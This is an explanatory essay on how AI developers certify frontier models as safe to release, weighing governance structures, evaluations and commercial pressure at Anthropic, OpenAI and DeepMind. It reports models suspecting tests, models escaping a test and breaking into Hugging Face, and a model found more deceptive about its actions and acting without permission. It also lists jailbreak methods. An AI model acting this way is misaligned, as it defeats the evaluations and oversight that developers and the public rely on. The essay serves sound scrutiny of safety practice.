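# Certifying that an AI model is safe to release, and judging certificates issued under commercial pressure

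## What a developer claims when it certifies a model

An AI developer certifies a model for release when it decides and states, in whatever form, that the model's risks are acceptable. That statement is the certificate. The company that built the model usually runs most of the tests, judges the results and writes the certificate, although the word may suggest approval by an independent authority. The company then earns money from the product.

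Certificates matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adopt a definition of general-purpose AI as systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore perform a variety of tasks. The same model may rewrite a bank's software and answer a virologist's questions. Unlike an engineer certifying a lift, who knows how people will use it, the developer of a frontier model has to consider uses that nobody planned. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a frontier system's abilities change with the prompts and tools around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

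### What counts as a release

A release makes a model available to people outside the company. Under staged access, the developer lets in a small group first, or only people it has vetted. A public product is open to anyone who signs up or pays, but the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users. Releasing downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is the hardest kind of release to undo, because anyone with a copy can run the model privately, train away its refusals and ignore a recall.

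A developer can release one model in two forms at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two products share identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those blocks. Anthropic therefore certifies a package of weights, users and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. When a developer makes the weights downloadable, most of that package no longer applies, so the claim has to hold for the weights almost alone.

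A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Staff may give an internal model access to code, computing power and confidential data that no customer could offer it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore also covers some unreleased models and describes a separate review before internal deployment. For misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic rates catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use. A certificate about release therefore covers the smaller part of the misalignment risk.

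### Why the claim is narrower than "safe"

A developer that certifies a model claims that named risks are below a stated level, given stated safeguards and the tests run so far, rather than that the model is "safe". The process follows ordinary risk management, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level. An organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with the criteria, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk meets them.

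Each part of the claim can narrow it considerably. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic addressed sabotage risk, its term for the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that this risk was not significant, calling it "very low but not negligible". The report did not cover threats in which people who intend harm play a central role, such as criminals using the model. Other claims are comparative. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such a claim is only as reliable as the earlier assessment of the more capable model.

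The levels come from a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model. Crossing a threshold does not always stop a release, as the following case shows.

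### The certificate for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. With it came a system card (also called a model card), the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The main risk conclusions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 come to this:

| Risk | Conclusion | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (threshold CB-1) | Anthropic treats the model as having the capability and releases it with safeguards | Expanded biological safeguards, the same as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 |
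| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Below the threshold | Only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, with several of its weaknesses still present |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold, with no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI | Internal measures, plus outside testing "consistent with" them |
| Misalignment | Risk of catastrophic harm is low | The August 2026 *Risk Report* |
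| Cyberattack | No indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities | Internal evaluations; for misuse, filters set with a temporarily wider safety margin |

Anthropic defines its two weapons thresholds by whom the model would help. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether the model has reached CB-1, so it assumes the model has and relies on safeguards. For CB-2, it relies on the model lacking the capability.

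Those limits are a matter of judgement. The CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 relies on the one for Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". In that earlier round, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero out of four. No expert gave it a four, the level of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic argued that the model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

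Several of the Opus 5.5 conclusions are that Anthropic looked for a danger and did not find it, so their value depends on how hard it looked. Testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation, so that they do not mistake a low score for inability. For example, Anthropic ran some of the Mythos 5.1 weapons tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals had been lowering the scores. Refusals are easier to overcome than a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged signs that Opus 5.5 often suspects a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

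Anthropic does not say what probability it means by "low" in these conclusions. It states each finding as "we" and does not name who approved the release. For everyday harms, it mostly compares the model with its predecessor. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations, but the summary gives no score at which the company would have held the model back. The same gap exists for more serious risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post about a later Claude release, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If nobody set that number beforehand, an outsider can check the tests but not the decision based on them.

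Anthropic published unflattering results. When it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a program that acts on a computer by itself) without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Publishing this was candid and useful, and the result also means that the certificate depends heavily on the safeguards around the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes some of them. Most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and biologists whose work the filters hinder can apply for verified access.

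For its conclusion about misalignment in Opus 5.5, Anthropic carries forward the overall assessment from its August *Risk Report*, which covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July, more than two months before Opus 5.5 came out. The report comes close to a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic builds the argument from eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its list of threats is sufficient. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This weakness is directly relevant to Opus 5.5, because Anthropic sees signs that the model often suspects it is being tested.

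The outside testing was real but limited. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR described its work as "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", and it did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR was therefore an outside evaluator, a body independent of the developer that tests the model itself. It did not act as an external auditor, which checks whether a developer's controls work and its statements are accurate. Anthropic accurately described outside findings as "consistent with" its own, but this supports less than a quick reader might suppose.

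### Who relies on which statement

A developer certifies a model in several ways, of which the system card is the most visible. Inside the company, a named person or body signs off on the release. The staff who launch the model rely on this sign-off, as does a board that wants to know who decided, but outsiders seldom see it. Researchers, journalists and business customers rely on the system card and on Anthropic's periodic risk reports, which cover all its models at once and are made public in redacted form. Regulators rely on reports and compliance documents that the law may require. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for regulatory compliance, covering California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

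Customers mostly see the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators and, in the next sentence, called Opus 5.5 the company's best performer to date on its automated alignment test. Both statements can be true, but a customer could easily conclude that METR had confirmed the alignment result. The announcement acknowledged that the alignment testing "still has limits".

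Investors get a much gloomier account in the prospectus, which a company files when it sells shares to the public. The company has a legal interest in naming every risk that could later hurt buyers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI systems that people misuse or that operate with a high degree of autonomy.

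In November 2026 two of these forms differed on whether Anthropic had reached one threshold, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one document concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the acceleration for the policy to apply, so an expectation is enough.

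thezvi accepts the second statement and rejects the first. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28; in 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model the factor reached two. The estimate concerned a different, internal model, so it cannot settle the matter for Mythos 5.2. It does make a confident "below two" hard to defend if the two models are as close in ability as he thinks. Someone who read only the system card would have known that the finding was shaky, but not that the company was about to declare the threshold met.

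### Commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is pressure to release a model early. It is financial when it comes from revenue, funding or a stock-market listing, and competitive when it comes from a rival's launch. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic faced both. Hindustan Times reports that the company's prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and an agreement to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available. At that rate, six months of computing power would cost more than the company's revenue for the half-year.

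Anthropic is under pressure to grow enough to meet commitments that thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at roughly $800 billion. It was not short of cash. He notes that it held $131 billion, had a positive cash flow in the first half of the year and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. He attributes most of its reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting revaluation of notes that convert into shares. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to speed up its own development. Anthropic competed openly with one of those rivals when it launched Opus 5.5. Exame reports that it compared the model's score of 66.4% on a test of programming tasks with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These pressures give outsiders a reason to check whether any tests were cut short, though they don't prove that any were.

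### Three questions about a disputed certificate

People who call a certificate "wrong" may mean that the model is dangerous, that the evidence did not support the statement, or that somebody behaved badly. It helps to ask separately:

1. Is the model safe, in the sense that its risks really are acceptable for the release in question?
2. Was the certificate justified by the evidence available when the developer issued it, at the confidence the developer expressed?
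3. Was the certifier at fault? A certifier can be at fault by claiming more than it believed, or by neglecting due diligence, the checks a careful developer makes before it certifies, in proportion to the possible harm.

Suppose a contractor tests a model for help with biological weapons and invents the results. The developer's head of safety examines the contractor's methods as carefully as anyone could ask, finds nothing wrong and signs the certificate. The model happens to be too weak to help anybody. It is therefore safe on this risk, but the certificate was unjustified because no real evidence supported it. The head of safety was not at fault. If she had noticed signs that the results were invented and signed anyway because a rival had launched that morning, she would have been at fault, though the model would still be safe on this risk and the certificate still unjustified.

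In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Whether the older rating was unjustified depends on what the company knew, and what it could reasonably have tested, when it wrote "very low".

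## How a release decision is made inside the labs

To judge what a company knew when it issued a certificate, an outsider needs to know who inside the company saw the evidence and who could have refused it. An appendix to OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), assigns each part of the decision to a person or body, so a reader can follow one company's process from start to finish before comparing others.

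OpenAI's framework covers a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, to conduct cyberattacks, and to speed up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two thresholds for each ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route without ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

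### Scoping and testing the model

A lab first has to decide whether the process applies. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release and to internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do. The company also applies the process when the conditions of use change, such as when it releases a model's weights or lets customers train the model further. Smaller updates go through it only if they bring unexpectedly large gains. The general test is whether the product has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no earlier safeguards report covers.

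When it is unclear whether a model is in scope, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company oversees the framework and advises on releases. Scoping is itself a safety decision, because staff need not bring a model to the group if they are confident it is out of scope.

Every model in scope then goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and the group can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. The scores alone don't determine the finding, because the group also weighs how reliable the tests were. It can therefore discount a reassuring score from a weak test, but it can also find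 reasons to dismiss a worrying one.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The company notes there that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence, which is a useful rule for doubtful cases. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That bar is far lower than the one for "severe harm" in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, so a danger can fall under the legal document but not the older one.

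### Choosing safeguards and writing the report

When a model crosses a threshold, staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen in the proposed release. For each one, they specify safeguards, a way to measure how well the safeguards work, and the level of performance the safeguards must reach. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models that cause the harm on their own. For malicious users, it might argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its refusals, that monitoring would catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that overseers would detect and stop it.

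The result is a Safeguards Report, which sets out the routes to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards from earlier ones. That is sensible for a company that updates its products often, but an error in an old report can carry over into many later certificates.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviews the case. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The group also looks at comparable models that other companies have released, and a separate clause allows OpenAI to change the safeguards it requires in response to a rival's conduct. Under the framework, the group must keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. It would therefore usually recommend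 limiting who may use a dangerous function before recommending a delay to the whole product.

### Advice, sign-off and the board

The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which here means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision to release and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can overrule the group's objections, and it can decide without the group's participation because, in the framework's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

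An argument for this arrangement is that it makes one identifiable person responsible, whereas a committee that could stall a launch indefinitely would not have to answer for the consequences. Its weakness is that the committee members who must tell the chief executive to wait owe their places to him or her. The framework has a fast track for urgent safety risks but sets no minimum time for reviewing an ordinary release, so the committee has the same formal role whether it receives its reports two days or two months before the launch date.

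The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive's release decisions. It has "visibility" into the process, can demand reports and can reverse a decision where necessary. It does not have to approve a release beforehand, and the framework sets no deadline for telling it about one. A reversal could therefore come after customers have started using the model. This matters less for a model on OpenAI's servers, which the company can withdraw, than for weights that people have downloaded.

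The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the agreements behind this arrangement require the business to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security, and allow the nonprofit to remove the business's directors. On paper, the committee has far more power than the advisory group. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees systemic risk.

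Internal objections leave a record. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports made to its advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. Outsiders have no such rights. An investigator with legal powers could probably find out later whether the chief executive had overruled the group, but a customer could not.

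### Publishing and monitoring

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each kind of ability and its reasons for the decision. For models beyond the High threshold, it also promises to describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. Outside testing depends on OpenAI judging that a release warrants it, and on suitable testers being "available and feasible".

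After release, OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. For its most capable models in the EU, it also considers every six months whether to update the report behind the certificate. OpenAI says it may skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable one in less than a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that will soon be out of date, but a company that releases models in quick succession could use it repeatedly while customers keep using the older model.

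### A framework under revision

OpenAI has changed these rules before. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the first version, under which the company scored each model again after applying safeguards and could release it only if it scored "medium" or below. The board had a veto. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and stopped rerunning capability tests on models with safeguards applied, an approach it called flawed. It now assesses how well each safeguard works and whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI now examines the safeguards more closely, but it has replaced a stated limit with a judgement that outsiders find harder to dispute.

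OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was again rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes some of the new practice. A model needs a safety review to move between each of three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases.

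The two oversight bodies remain, but the wording about them is looser. In the 2025 text, the advisory group reviews every release in scope, while in the November account, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The group may now see fewer releases, or the new wording may only reflect the larger number of decisions, since the company now reviews models at stages long before release.

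### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the decision

Anthropic has given its safety officer a stronger formal position. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive decided on releases jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the company designs and follows the policy properly. The officer's duties included approving release decisions, which, read literally, allowed the officer to block a release, although the policy had no procedure for a deadlock. Before going ahead with a release, the two had to share their decision and the supporting report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that elects some of the directors, but they did not need the consent of either.

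Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around the periodic risk reports described earlier. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 does not name who approved the release, so readers cannot tell from it whether the same two people still decide.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets thresholds called "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the 2025 text, when a model reaches one, its developers write a safety case, and general release waits until the appropriate corporate governance body finds the case adequate. That body can therefore block the release, which neither OpenAI's advisory group nor Anthropic's board could do under the rules above. However, the text does not specify who sits on the body for a given release, or whether Google's senior executives could overrule it.

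| Company and text | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse the release | If the safety side objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse the decision | Leadership can go ahead; the committee can still step in |
| Anthropic, policy of 2025 | Staff, through written reports; experts in high-stakes cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The officer, by withholding approval | The policy has no procedure for a deadlock |
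| Google DeepMind, framework of 2025 | Model developers, through a safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body, by rejecting the safety case | General release waits |

Meta, xAI and Amazon have published frameworks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that all three set capability thresholds and promise to secure model weights and apply safeguards on release. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. A numerical limit is easier for outsiders to check than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", as long as the benchmark measures the relevant danger.

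### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. The researchers, who worked at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disagrees with a score can see the basis for it.

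Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already named.

Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies for an executive risk officer, a senior person who oversees risk across the company. The median score was 0%. Only Anthropic, with 75%, documented something similar in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each received 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own rules. The researchers also found it unclear at many companies who makes the final decision or holds a veto. They point out that such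 functions help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

Low scores are partly to be expected in a young field. To separate what is hard from what companies have merely left out, the researchers calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median score was 20%. This was the widest gap under any of the four headings. One interpretation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, the lack of people with the standing to challenge management is the easiest of these weaknesses to fix.

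The study has limits, several of which the researchers state. They scored what companies had written down, so a firm would lose marks if its risk officer was effective but undocumented, and would keep them if it ignored its own framework. They scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The benchmark came from an earlier paper that several of them had also written. The near-absence of risk officers and internal auditors from the documents is still striking, because a quotation can easily show that a company has described such a role. The scores predate the 2026 revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

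### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold, so its release tested the strictest part of the framework. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

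On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called this a preliminary assessment and had not yet classified the model. OpenAI paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's cyber abilities before release. The announcement followed a July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

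Parts of the work were still on hold on 18 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra workloads would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to systems that met the new security standard. The company also described a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, set no end date for the pause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that however long it took to meet the requirements was "how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

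Two weeks later, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that further evidence and tests had led it to believe that the model met the Critical threshold. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that OpenAI also believed its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release, and that it would limit access to the cyber functions. OpenAI left the detailed results for the system card.

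OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the rollout began. It includes a section on the model's use inside OpenAI, as well as outside evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system in expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them.

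The steps of the decision left very different amounts of public evidence:

| Step | Public record for Astra |
|---|---|
| Scope | 7 August: OpenAI applies the framework to the unreleased model |
| Tests against thresholds | 7 August: Critical not ruled out; 1 September: Critical; 3 September: results in the system card |
| Safeguards | Security controls on 7 August, monitoring on 18 August, judged sufficient on 1 September |
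| Internal reports | Internal documents; the system card is the public counterpart |
| Safety group's advice | Required by the framework, with no duty to publish it |
| Decision | 1 September: stated as the company's belief; the framework assigns it to the chief executive or a designated person |
| Board | Entitled to review the decision, with no duty to announce that it has |
| Publication | System card, 3 September |
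| Monitoring | 18 August: system described; 18 November: monitoring in place across most uses of frontier models |

Outsiders can find the exact dates of the classification, the safeguards and the publication. The framework sets rules for the advice, the sign-off and the board's role, but does not guarantee outsiders a record of them. They would have to ask OpenAI whether anyone had objected to Astra's release.

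The timing also limited outside scrutiny, because the public could examine the case for releasing OpenAI's most dangerous model to date only after the decision. OpenAI announced its conclusion 25 days after the first warning and published the supporting evidence two days later, when the release was already under way. The early warning was useful, and the framework did not require the company to invite comment before a launch.

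It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The 2025 framework required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework has detailed requirements only for High, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August it paused the work that failed the new controls, but not all work on Astra.

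OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet classified the model in August, and that the new controls were the required standard, still being developed. A critic could answer that under the framework, staff should treat even a model that is only forecast to reach Critical with extreme caution, and that outsiders saw the required safeguards emerge during the same weeks that the company was preparing to declare them sufficient. The public evidence indicates that OpenAI took the threshold seriously enough to interrupt valuable work, but it does not establish that the company set the standard independently of the model that had to meet it.

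According to InfoQ, OpenAI's system card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. This weakens the case for the safeguards, because the 2025 framework lists readable and faithful reasoning among the possible protections against a misaligned model. OpenAI was right to disclose the decline, but its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient had to rest more heavily on the other protections.

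The limit on cyber functions turned out to be a stage in the release. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer in its programme for advanced security work. For those customers, the certificate depends much less on the model refusing to help and much more on how well OpenAI vetted them.

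## The tests and the written case that a certificate needs

Outsiders can rarely see the sign-off, but they can ask what the developer did before it. A developer can prove due diligence only if each step leaves a record that others can check. The list below draws on promises in developers' frameworks and on what statisticians and safety engineers ask for.

1. Test the version that will ship. If the developer trains the model further, adds a tool or loosens a filter after the tests, customers get a product that nobody has tested. Every result should carry a version label, and the developer should give a reason whenever it reuses a result from another version.
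2. Make a serious effort at elicitation. As METR notes, early safety frameworks already promised tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. The record should show how long the testers worked, which tools the model had, whether they removed its refusals, and whether the same method succeeds on a model known to have the ability.
3. Test the safeguards against determined misuse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists published ways round a refusal, such as translating a request, encoding it, putting it in the past tense or wrapping it in role play. A model that refuses only familiar wording has learned to recognise the wording and not the harm. The developer should therefore report how often unfamiliar kinds of attack succeed.
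4. Test long conversations and tool use as well as single prompts. Single questions could miss a weakness like Opus 5.5's low refusal rate as an agent. Testers should also repeat their prompts. The researchers behind *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts, and warn that models with similar benchmark scores may fail at very different rates.
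5. Give outside evaluators time and access. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a broader arrangement from November 2026. OpenAI promised Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire whatever each evaluation needs from its source code, saved model versions, training and test data, monitoring systems and staff. The record should list what the evaluators saw, for how long, and who paid them.
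6. Record dissent. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises, include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, exercises in which staff assume that a decision has gone wrong and explain why. Staff should date the record before the sign-off, and whoever overrules an objection should write a reply.
7. Set limits before seeing results. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" in OpenAI's 2025 framework is too loose to be such a limit. Kaur asks developers to register beforehand which harms they will test for, how low a failure rate the tests can detect, how they will choose the test cases, and how they will decide.

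The first two items are in tension. To learn the most a model can do, testers switch off its refusals, so the model they study is no longer the one customers will get. A careful developer needs to know both what the model can do without safeguards and how often people get past the safeguards on the finished product. Anthropic's weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 sensibly used a helpful-only model, but it was an earlier version, so readers still need a reason to believe the later one is no more capable.

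Limits set in advance matter most when a result is close. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. That is strong evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch. However, the reasons thezvi quotes from a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems compare the model with its predecessor and include no score at which a release has to stop, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better model.

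### What "no failures found" is worth

Developers often support a certificate with a test that found no failures. Suppose testers send a model n independent requests and none produces a harmful answer. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. It is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

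Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1%, both with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the test method. A model that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials in fewer than 5% of attempts.

| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures to expect at that rate in a million uses |
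|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. It is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. Whether 1,000 failures in a million uses is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company might tolerate that many rude answers, but not that many usable instructions for a weapon.

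The failure rate from a test can be applied to a million uses only if those uses are like the ones in the test. If one use in 10,000 is an attempt to get help with a weapon, a million uses contain 100 such attempts, and if the model fails to stop 1% of them, about one succeeds. But someone whose attempt fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

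Kaur applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so passing them all is good evidence against a failure rate that high. A model that fails once in 1,000 would pass them all 59% of the time. For rarer failures, a perfect score is the likely result whether or not the model is dangerous.

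Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are useful for common failures and nearly useless for rare, catastrophic ones. When the question is whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Below a failure rate of roughly one in 750, the run with one failure is stronger evidence than the clean run.

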